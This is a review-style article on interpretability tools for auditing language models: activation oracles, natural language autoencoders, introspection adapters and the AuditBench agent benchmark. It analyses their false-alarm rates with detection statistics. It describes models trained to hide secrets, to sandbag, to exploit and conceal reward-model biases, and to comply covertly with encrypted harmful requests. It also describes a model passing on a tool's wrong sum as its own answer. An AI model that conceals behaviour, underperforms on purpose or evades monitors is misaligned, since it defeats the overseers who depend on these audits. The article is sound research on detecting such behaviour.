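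These oracles were often confident in the wrong word. When one trained on a "leaf" target read activations from such a target, its top answer averaged 86% probability, but "leaf" averaged only 28%. With targets trained to refuse questions about the secret, the specialist oracles spread their probability over far fewer words than the base oracle did. Oracles trained on other secrets did so to the same degree, so the narrow spread didn't indicate a blind spot either. With more cooperative targets, the pattern was mixed. Repeated sampling would have the same problem, because an answer with 85% probability passes a filter requiring at least eight matching samples out of ten 82% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

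An auditor could easily run into this problem, because when no version of the model from before the hidden behavior is available for training the oracle, the obvious substitute is the suspect model itself. A second oracle with different training offers a partial check. When Bersia and Gaintseva gave one target two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", each oracle was worse at finding the word it had been trained on. The blind spot was in the oracle, not the target, so a disagreement between two such oracles can reveal a gap that wouldn't show in either one's confidence.

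## Natural language autoencoders: reading explanations that are partly invented

An activation oracle answers a question, and the question can suggest the answer. If a researcher asks whether the target thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may answer "Yes" just because that is a plausible reply. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, gets no question and writes a few short paragraphs about whatever an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention of Russian is therefore better evidence. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began. Those mentions led the researchers to faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

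NLA explanations also contain many invented details, so an auditor needs a rule for deciding which sentences to believe.

### Training on reconstruction

An NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the target. The *verbalizer* receives one activation, h, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes an explanation, z, sampled at a temperature of 1. The *reconstructor* reads z and outputs a vector, AR(z). Training minimizes the average squared distance between this vector and the original:

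L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstruction error is averaged over activations from a large body of text and the explanations sampled for them. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

Untrained copies write nonsense about activations, so both models first learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a piece of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it.

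Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the average every time, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The Claude summaries alone brought the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

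### Why false sentences can reconstruct well

The loss has no term for whether the explanation is true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that a good reconstruction shows the text is sufficient to identify the activation, even if it describes the activation wrongly.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will be able to tell true accounts from false ones. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "honest" where it should write "deceptive", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before computing its vector. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a human reader would believe the opposite of the truth.

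Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, came close to building such a system. They trained two NLAs for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The first started from normal Claude summaries, and the second from summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. The second NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the first. On 1,000 new texts, a Claude judge rated 0.7% of the second NLA's claims true of the text, against 7.6% of the first's.

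This may be partly because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to lie about everything else. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA only on the paragraph about the last word, it still reached 0.67.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in a released NLA for the same model. Each test replaced one specific claim with a false alternative and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The change made a clear difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That figure is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the result suggests that a verbalizer is penalized little or not at all for most wrong details.

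### Which claims are usually false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text to study false claims in its explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims that the text could confirm or refute, then judged how specific each claim was and whether it was true. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations.

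The false claims were usually on topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle that the passage did not name. A reader can catch this kind of error by checking the passage. Claims about what the model was planning can't be checked this way, and they could be more or less accurate than the checkable ones.

Open-weight NLAs do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of their claims. Yet a language model that saw only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

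Findings differ on how more training affects the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant. In Zhang and Turner's normal NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, and Lek and colleagues saw confabulation rise with FVE in all three models they retrained. These last two results come from much smaller models than Opus 4.6, which may explain the difference.

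An explanation that gets the theme right is of limited use for choosing between accounts that share that theme. Denamganaï gave a language model one true account of a conversation and several versions with one or two claims changed, and asked it to rank them using the NLA's explanation. The gain was scored on a scale where 0% is the model's result with shuffled explanations and 100% is a perfect ranking. It was 12% with the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B, about 25% with those for Gemma-3-12B, and 92% to 100% with the transcript itself. An auditor faces this kind of choice when distinguishing flattery from deference to the user's mistakes.

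### Believing only what recurs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several tokens. To test this, they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim made at the final token. Recurring claims were more likely to be true.

This rule is a detection threshold like the agreement rate over repeated samples, except that each sample comes from a different activation. How well it works depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose 28% of claims about entities are true, and that a true claim has a 60% chance of recurring independently at each of the nine earlier tokens, while a false one has a 20% chance. If an auditor accepts only claims that recur at five or more of those tokens, 73% of the true claims and 2% of the false ones pass, so about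 94% of the accepted claims are true.

Now suppose the false claims recur at the same average rate, but one in five recurs at every token and the others never do. The rule then accepts 20% of the false claims, and only 59% of the accepted claims are true.

Real errors probably lie between these cases. Neighboring activations carry much of the same context, and the same verbalizer explains them all. If it names the wrong king at one token in a passage about the Joseon dynasty, it is likely to name the same wrong king at the next.

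In an extreme example, Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every Claude summary. After the first stage of training, the verbalizer ended every explanation with it, so the sentence would have passed any recurrence test. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a constant sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor. False claims that vary with the topic do help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove them, and they are also the errors most likely to recur across one passage and sound convincing.

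A strict recurrence rule also misses true findings that appear at only one token. In one test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 as though the tool had returned it. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model wrote the answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

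How much this matters depends on the behavior. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations named a target's secret word far more often at the start of its reply than anywhere else. When a target had invented a record or a status report, explanations from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal the invention. Requiring recurrence would therefore hide many of the secret words but far fewer of the inventions.

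### Reconstruction error as a confidence score

Each NLA explanation comes with a score for how well it reconstructs the activation. The evidence is mostly against auditors using this as a confidence score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, it grew more when they deleted a true claim than a false one. But it also grew more when they deleted an on-topic false claim than an irrelevant one, so more believable inventions score better. The differences were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

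Scoring whole explanations doesn't seem to work better. In an informal replication on the AuditBench models, keeping a random selection of explanations worked best on single responses, and keeping the worst-reconstructed ones worked best on longer conversations. There were only five runs per model, so the order could be partly chance. A possible reason for the result is that unusual activations are both hard to reconstruct and informative about unusual behavior, in which case discarding poorly reconstructed explanations would remove what the auditor is looking for.

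A high score can also come from a private code, in which the two models use false wording to pass information. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial texts whose content was fully known, and detected them using a second, separately trained reconstructor. With the original reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the coded claims affected the reconstruction, but only 8% to 23% did with the second, while true claims kept their effect.

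Codes of this sort don't explain most false claims in existing NLAs. Paraphrasing the Claude explanations or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly, which suggests that the information is in their ordinary meaning. Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in the Gemma NLA but not in the Qwen one, and both failed to distinguish true accounts from close alternatives.

### Measuring a belief that nobody can observe

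One of the main uses of NLAs is to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't mention it. The results can't be verified directly, because nobody can observe what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead looked for changes that should raise or lower the suspicion and checked whether the NLA's measurement moved in the same direction.

A grader read the explanations for 50 random tokens from each response. If any of those explanations referred to a test or benchmark, the transcript counted as aware. Two authors graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

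Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares how often its method flagged a model's suspicion of being tested, in evaluations and in real use. The rate was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion. It was under 1% for ordinary Claude.ai conversations. The method also flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations, and the paper treats this 4% as an approximate noise floor. Ten of 16 evaluations exceeded 5%, but with only 50 controls the true floor could be as high as 14%, so the weaker results among those ten are uncertain.

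A second comparison used prompts rewritten to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted to identify it. On all 11 evaluations, the realistic version had an equal or lower rate of measured awareness, although several differences were within the noise.

The third added a vector to the model's activations to push them toward or away from representing a test. Measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations.

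Each comparison has a different weakness. Benchmark questions have a recognizable format, so an explanation could mention an exam because of that format and not because the model suspects it is being tested. Rewriting the questions removes both the format and the grounds for suspicion, so it can't separate their effects. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but shows only that the verbalizer can detect a signal the researchers added. Together, the comparisons are reasonable evidence that a higher reading usually goes with more suspicion.

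They don't show how often the model suspects a test. The "any of 50" rule is arbitrary, as the authors say, and a different number of tokens would give a different rate. If every token in a group of transcripts had the same independent chance of a flag, the measured rates would change as follows:

| Tokens read per transcript | SWE-bench Verified | Internal coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 0.8% |
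| 50 (measured) | 26% | 4% |
| 500 | 95% | 34% |

The benchmark ranks higher in every row, but nothing in the data favors 26% over 6% or 95% as an estimate of how often the model suspects a test. (Flags in real transcripts probably cluster, so the changes would be smaller.)

Even the ranking can fail when the evidence is concentrated in a few places. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being tested more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed the relevant passage. Even explanations from tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it.

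### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with an implanted motive. The model's training included invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the Haiku model knew it was exploiting the biases.

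Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic. Agents without one succeeded in under 3%, even with other tools for reading activations. The NLA was not trained on the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the target and so inherited some information about them. Its explanations sometimes named the fictional study even when the prompt was a general question.

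The NLA helped the agents connect a behavior they had already seen to the motive behind it, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors they found. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read.

Every run examined the model with the hidden motive, so these figures don't measure how often an agent with an NLA would report a hidden motive in a model that has none.

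### The tools at the end of 2026

Two recent changes to training reduce false claims. In one, Lek and colleagues replaced the single reconstructed vector with a model of all the activations that an explanation could describe. For Gemma-3-12B, this lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, while the explanations kept about the same amount of useful information.

Rewarding true claims had made explanations vague, but Bazzani and Mossing largely avoided this by using the reward only in a short final phase. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate. The grader ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so the claims auditors care about most may not have improved. Bazzani and Mossing's test for invented records did include clean transcripts, and about 1% of explanations from these wrongly indicated an invention.

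It is also impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighboring activations to cover more text with fewer explanations. This helped reveal inventions that ran through a whole passage but diluted secret words that appeared at only a single token.

Lindsey cites two recent examples to support the worry about unwritten reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

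## Introspection adapters: self-reports with a high false-alarm rate

An introspection adapter has the target model describe itself, whereas activation oracles and natural language autoencoders use a second model to describe what is happening inside the target. Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter that helped an auditing agent identify more of AuditBench's hidden behaviors than any earlier tool. The adapter also makes models report behaviors they don't have, and most of the published results count only the correct reports.

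### Training one adapter on hundreds of models

The researchers fine-tuned 682 copies of one base model, usually Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in eight categories. Some copies had a backdoor, such as introducing errors only when asked to fix spelling. Others mentioned tidal pools in every context, played a harmful or benign character, or answered math questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. For most categories, the researchers instructed a model to act out the behavior and kept the responses that a language-model judge accepted as examples of it.

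Each copy is the base model M plus a small set of weights, Δ_i, that carries its behavior. All the copies share one introspection adapter, A. The researchers attached A to one copy after another and asked questions such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?" They changed only A, so as to minimize

L(A) = −E log p(y | x, M + Δ_i + A)

Here x is the question and y is the correct first-person description, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". The question usually doesn't reveal the behavior, so A has to learn to make the model describe whatever Δ_i changed. But A can also reduce the loss by learning which descriptions are common in the training set, and the model then gives one of those when A doesn't elicit a better one.

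The next stage, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), was meant to reduce confabulation. The researchers had kept back 10% of the behaviors. They let the adapter describe those models, and a judge scored each description from 1 to 10. They then formed pairs in which the preferred description, y⁺, scored at least 7 and the rejected one, y⁻, at least two points less. They also added the true description with a score of 10 and descriptions of unrelated behaviors with a score of 1. The standard DPO loss for a pair is

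L = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻))])

where p is the probability under the adapter in training, p₀ is the probability before this stage, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the adapter may move. The loss falls when the preferred description gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Neither stage teaches the adapter to report nothing, because every copy has a behavior to describe. On the judge's scale, a generic answer such as "I try to be helpful" gets 3 or 4 points and a false confession gets 1 or 2, so neither can be the preferred answer in a pair. DPO therefore teaches the adapter to prefer a true confession to a false one, but not to prefer a generic answer to a false confession.

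### Hits, and how often they occur

On AuditBench, an agent with access to the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for activation oracles. A run counted as a success if at least one of the agent's ten predictions was right. When the researchers questioned the models directly, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

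"At least once" is a lenient standard. A model that gives the right description in 3% of its answers has a 95% chance of giving it at least once in 100 independent answers. The rate per answer can therefore be much lower than 50 out of 56. For adapters on the smaller Qwen3-14B, it averaged at most about 10% on AuditBench, although it reached 64% for new behaviors from the same categories as the training models. Shenoy and colleagues point out in their blog post that this rate measures only true positives and doesn't show whether a behavior would surface in practice.

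They addressed the second problem in a test on covert fine-tuning attacks, training nine models to answer encrypted harmful requests with encrypted harmful replies but behave normally in plain text. With the adapter attached, 7% to 28% of each model's answers contained an admission of complying with harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grouped 100 answers in batches of ten and condensed the groups into five suspicions, favoring patterns that appeared in several batches. At least one suspicion was right in 57.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models had at least one successful run. None of the adapter's answers mentioned the cipher.

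Recurring confabulations also survive this grouping. In the paper's example of a successful run, the correct suspicion was second on the list, below the claim that the model downplays medical emergencies, which Shenoy and colleagues describe as a common hallucination of the adapter.

The procedure also produces five suspicions for a benign model. Each attacked model was first trained on 20,000 harmless examples to teach it a cipher, then on 317 harmful ones. A model trained only on the harmless examples would make a good control. Without one, it is hard to know how much a suspicion of "uncritical compliance" should count against a customer's model.

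### What the adapter reports when it misses

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with an implanted behavior and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers was right.

The adapter's scores ranged from 100% on a model that slips French phrases into English replies to 0% on one that switches to French entirely. On the second model, at least 99% of the 500 answers confidently described some other behavior. The same was true of a model that rephrases everything as a request for cooperation, even though that model came from Shenoy and colleagues' own collection. Across all eight models, 59% of the answers described a distinctive behavior that was wrong.

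The fine-tuning recipe mattered too. When Kutsyk and Zieliński retrained the French-phrases model with a larger fine-tuning module, the adapter's score fell from 100% to 10%. An auditor testing someone else's model may not know which recipe the developer used, so they can't tell whether a low score means the behavior is absent.

Kutsyk and Zieliński also tested their own method, which trains a separate adapter for each target and needs the target's training data. It had a positive score on all eight models and gave wrong descriptions in 29% of answers. Human raters found a smaller advantage over the original adapter than the language-model judge did. By the human raters' labels, the original adapter confabulated 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as the new one.

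With both methods, answers often described the right behavior but included an invented trigger for it, such as a user's greeting in Spanish.

### Sandbagging claims as a detection signal

Only one of Shenoy and colleagues' tests comes with a false-alarm rate. It used two sandbagging models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained for an auditing game. Because the adapter got their details wrong, the researchers counted any claim of deliberate underperformance. Such claims appeared in 33.0% of answers from the two sandbagging models and 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't sandbag. If each answer is a case, the sensitivity is

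d′ = z(0.330) − z(0.158) = −0.44 + 1.00 = 0.56

This is weak evidence. The *likelihood ratio* shows what a single claim is worth to an auditor:

LR = P(claim | sandbagger) / P(claim | other model) = 0.330 / 0.158 = 2.1

Multiplying the prior odds that a model sandbags by this ratio gives the odds after one such claim. If one model in ten sandbags, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 2.1:9, a probability of 19%.

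The criterion is 0.72, which would normally indicate a strict auditor. But this criterion covers only claims of sandbagging, and an answer that doesn't mention sandbagging usually reports some other misbehavior. The adapter can therefore have a moderate false-alarm rate for each behavior and still report some misbehavior in nearly every model.

Shenoy and colleagues warn that the difference may not reflect sandbagging, because the two sandbagging models may share some incidental feature, such as response style, with the sandbaggers in the training set. Each comparison model had some other hidden behavior, and the researchers had no benign version of Llama-70B to use as a control. The researchers also used a different adapter from the one in the AuditBench and cipher tests. They included sandbaggers in its training, because that improved the results on these two models, and left out the benign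 characters.

### Twenty answers from one model

Asking more questions can strengthen weak evidence. Suppose that every sandbagger makes the claim in 33% of answers, every other model does so in 15.8%, and all answers are independent. Flagging any model that makes the claim in at least six of 20 answers would then catch 69% of sandbaggers and wrongly flag 8.3% of other models, raising d′ from 0.56 to about 1.9. Seven such claims in 20 answers would give a likelihood ratio of about 9.

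But answers from one model are no more independent than an auditor's repeated samples, and the 15.8% is only an average over models. In an extreme case, the average would still be 15.8% if sandbagging claims appeared in 60% of the answers from a fifth of the innocent models and in 4.75% of the answers from the rest.

| Rule | Sandbaggers flagged | Innocent models flagged if all have the same rate | Innocent models flagged if a fifth confabulate heavily |
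|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 33% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| At least 1 of 20 | over 99.9% | 97% | 70% |
| At least 6 of 20 | 69% | 8.3% | 20% |
| At least 30 of 100 | 77% | under 0.1% | 20% |

If confabulation rates differ between models, asking 100 questions instead of 20 leaves the false-alarm rate at 20%, because any test that flags most sandbaggers also flags the heavy confabulators.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent answers k related ones are worth:

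k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in single answers that comes from differences between models:

ρ = Var(p_model) / (p̄ × (1 − p̄))

In this formula, p_model is each model's own rate of false claims and p̄ is the average rate. In the uneven example, ρ is about 0.37, so 20 answers are equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones. A hundred answers are equivalent to 2.7, which is about the maximum, 1/ρ, for any number of answers.

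Nobody has published ρ for an introspection adapter, but there are signs that it is high. The sandbagging reports repeatedly mentioned passwords and current events. In the informal study *who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* (2026), the unmodified Llama model falsely confessed when given a neutral opening to continue. Its false claims tended to converge on submarines, with or without the adapter.

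Base models also differ in how often they falsely confess. According to *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with no implanted behavior falsely confessed to four AuditBench behaviors, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. A threshold set on Qwen models would therefore be too low for Llama models.

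An auditor needs to know how much the number of false claims varies between clean models. With a single clean control, the auditor in the uneven example would have an 80% chance of picking a model from the quiet group and wrongly concluding that false claims are rare. Asking that model more questions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. With 60 clean models and 20 answers from each, the auditor would expect about 12 heavy confabulators and could see that the six-claim rule flags one clean model in five. The controls also need to resemble the audited models in base model and fine-tuning recipe, since both affect what the adapter reports.

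### Does the training mix move the threshold?

Shenoy and colleagues also tested how the choice of training models affects the adapter by training adapters, without the DPO stage, on every combination of seven of the eight categories. On AuditBench models with harmful behaviors, the adapters' answers were correct 40.5% of the time on average when training excluded the benign characters and 25.6% when it included them. Their explanation is that many examples of benign helpfulness make the adapter less likely to predict a harmful behavior.

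In the terms of signal detection theory, this explanation describes a stricter threshold for harmful findings. But a hit rate alone can't distinguish a stricter threshold from lower sensitivity. Suppose that the adapter trained without benign characters falsely reports these behaviors in 15% of answers from clean models. Several things could have happened when the researchers added the benign characters:

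| Adapter | Hit rate | False-alarm rate (assumed) | d′ | Criterion c | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without benign characters | 40.5% | 15% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 2.7 |
| With them, false alarms unchanged | 25.6% | 15% | 0.38 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| With them, false alarms halved | 25.6% | 7.3% | 0.80 | 1.05 | 3.5 |
| With them, false alarms nearly gone | 25.6% | 2% | 1.40 | 1.35 | 13 |

The published hit rates are consistent with three possibilities. If false alarms stayed at 15%, the benign examples made the adapter a worse detector. If they fell to 7.3%, the adapter discriminates exactly as well as before but applies a stricter threshold, and an operator could compensate by requiring fewer mentions. If they fell to 2%, the adapter with the lower hit rate is the better detector, and each of its positive reports is much stronger evidence.

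There is reason to expect both sensitivity and threshold to change somewhat. Every mix of seven that includes the benign characters lacks one of the other categories, so the adapter learned from fewer kinds of unusual behavior and could be less sensitive. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Only one mix of seven leaves out the benign characters, so the 40.5% presumably comes from a single adapter, and Shenoy and colleagues attribute much of the variation between mixes to chance differences between training runs.

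Without false-alarm rates, researchers who choose a mix by hit rate alone will tend to select the most lenient adapter. A provider that screens thousands of honest customers might prefer the adapter that scored 25.6%.

### Did preference training reduce false alarms?

Shenoy and colleagues trained two adapters on the same seven categories, one with the DPO stage and one without. The adapter with DPO gave more correct descriptions, especially on AuditBench. They hypothesize that DPO reduces the false-positive rate by suppressing confabulated behaviors.

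The comparison measured only hits. When a target has a behavior, an adapter that stops describing the wrong behavior can describe the right one instead, so the higher hit rate is some evidence that DPO reduces confabulation on guilty models. A clean model has no behavior to describe, and the training pairs contain no example of what the adapter should say in that case. Suppose DPO raised the rate of correct reports from 25% to 40% and the rate of false ones from 10% to 20%. Then d′ would barely change, going from 0.61 to 0.59. Running both adapters on the same set of clean models would show how DPO affects the false-alarm rate.

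Shenoy and colleagues note that DPO may help partly because it replaces ordinary training that had stopped being useful. They base this on another experiment, in which an adapter trained on only 40% of the behaviors, without DPO, did as well on AuditBench as one trained on all of them.

### Behaviors invented for the original model

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge, without giving a figure, that the adapter has a high false-positive rate and tends to attribute behaviors from its training set to models that don't have them. They found this especially pronounced on the base model, where many of the reported behaviors were false in this way. This is the clearest evidence of false alarms, because nobody had added a behavior to that model.

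This complicates their finding that an adapter can reveal behaviors already present in the model it starts from. They took two AuditBench models as new starting points and trained an adapter on copies of each, without teaching it the AuditBench behavior. The adapter then reported that behavior in 8% of answers for one model and 10% for the other. They compare these rates with 0%, the rate at which the same models confessed without the adapter. That comparison shows that the adapter makes the models confess more often. To show that the confessions depend on the behavior, the researchers would also need to know how often the adapter reports the behavior in a model that lacks it. One of the two behaviors was giving Anthropic researchers uniformly positive feedback. *Did you lie?* reports that plain Llama falsely confessed to this behavior on 20% of the relevant questions. The questions were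 different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 0% is probably too low a baseline.

Shenoy and colleagues suggest three remedies: better DPO training, calibration, and a way for the adapter to abstain. One of their side experiments could help with calibration. They trained an adapter to answer yes-or-no questions about whether it has a given behavior, and it answered correctly more than 90% of the time. An auditor could use such questions to check a free-text confession, and the margin between "Yes" and "No" would provide an adjustable threshold. The check would need its own clean controls, because an adapter that invents a behavior may also answer "Yes" when asked about it.

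Two later projects added a form of abstention. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a model to describe what another model had learned, based on the change in that model's weights. A quarter of the training examples contained either no change or random noise, and the correct answer for these was that nothing had been learned. The training loss on these examples fell quickly, but the paper reports no false-alarm rate for them. Random noise may also be easier to recognize than an innocent customer's fine-tune, which makes real changes to the weights. Even with 100 attempts per update, the model correctly described only 2% of new facts and 16% of new behaviors.

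Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used more realistic cases in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, most with no deliberate hidden behavior, and measured whether each had become safer or riskier than its base model in 13 categories of harmful request. They then trained adapters to report the change, with "largely unchanged" as one of the answers.

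On new models and new categories, a standard adapter gave the right direction 47.0% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 43.6% for Gemma3-12B. Always giving the most common training answer would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%. The adapter did better than this baseline on a measure that weights each answer equally, so its reports contained some information. A redesigned adapter that processes the fine-tuning changes separately reached 56.3% and 51.9%. These accuracies count misses and false accusations together, so an auditor would still need to know how often the adapters called an unchanged model riskier.

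## Auditing agents that hand in a list of suspicions

Auditing agents can use activation oracles and introspection adapters as tools. Many of the published success rates for such agents, including the 59% with an introspection adapter, come from AuditBench, which counts one correct suspicion in a list of ten as success. This makes it hard to tell a discerning agent from one that lists suspicions indiscriminately.

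### The AuditBench protocol

Sheshadri and colleagues made their 56 targets by training each of 14 behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. They taught the behavior through either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Averaged over all tools, the agents' success rate varied with the training method, from 51.3% of audits on the easiest type of target to 22.2% on the hardest.

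The agent chats with the target, keeps a research log and writes a file for each suspicion. The file should state what triggers the behavior, what changes, which similar prompts did not trigger it, and how confident the agent is. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent must cut its files down to at most ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the whole list with the true behavior and returns 1 if any suspicion matches and 0 otherwise. The researchers repeated this 16 times per target with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

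The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool has another model write the openings of up to 100 documents, which the target then continues as plain text, outside the chat format in which it learned to withhold information.

The instructions encourage a very lenient threshold for listing a suspicion. They tell the agent that the target definitely has a planted quirk, and that it should keep looking even if it is certain it has found the quirk. They also ask it to finish with close to ten suspicions if the evidence supports that many, and not to delete a weak one just because another seems stronger. This is sensible advice under the benchmark's rules, because every target does have a quirk and wrong predictions aren't penalized.

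The paper reports no audits of clean models and does not score wrong predictions. The unmodified Llama model serves only as a baseline in checks on the targets, such as how strongly they show their behaviors. The confidence the agent writes in its files does not affect the score.

The closest thing to a check on wrong predictions is a scan of 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviors that nobody had planted. It found one real behavior, in which the target finished its answer and then invented the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the sampled transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues traced it to a mistake in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. They could not reliably reproduce the other unplanted behaviors, which appeared in under 1% of about 17,000 new samples. A prediction missing from the answer key can therefore be true, but many such predictions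 probably describe a chance event in one conversation.

### What a correct list is worth

If every list contains the full ten predictions and at most one is correct, an agent with a 58% success rate averages 0.58 correct predictions and 9.42 wrong ones per list. A finding picked at random from its reports would have about a 6% chance of being correct.

An agent could also score well without examining the target. AuditBench has 14 behaviors, each with the same number of targets, so an agent that always handed in the same ten would succeed in 71% of audits, more than the real agent does with any of the tools. The real agent isn't given the 14 behaviors, but it may be able to predict what researchers tend to implant. People commonly suspect chatbots of flattery, deference to users, self-promotion, emotional attachment and invented citations. All five are among the 14, and a fixed list containing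 them would succeed in 36% of audits, about as often as the agent with chat alone.

The agent isn't only guessing, because its success depends heavily on the evidence it gets. On one target that opposes AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with activation oracles. But the published figures don't show how much of the 35.5% comes from guessing. Researchers could find out without new audits by giving the judge lists that the agent wrote about other targets. If lists written about flattering models often "match" the behavior of a model that hardcodes test answers, the scoring is too generous.

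The answer key can also be unfair to the agent. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B for ones that clearly showed their behavior when compared with the original model, and used seven. If a behavior rarely appears, an agent that reports nothing unusual may be describing the model accurately, but AuditBench counts the report as a failure.

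### Overlooked evidence and false leads

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. A judge that knew the true behavior read each tool's output and decided whether it would point an auditor toward that behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

This is partly because recognizing evidence for a known behavior is easier than guessing an unknown behavior from the evidence. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features with short labels. For the model that hardcodes test answers, the labels mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who already knew the behavior would easily see that these labels were relevant, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

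Agents also neglect their tools. Agents given a basic version of the text-completion tool never used it in two thirds of audits. The version that reached 58.0% works better largely because it generates and runs many prompts at once, so the agent doesn't have to keep prompting.

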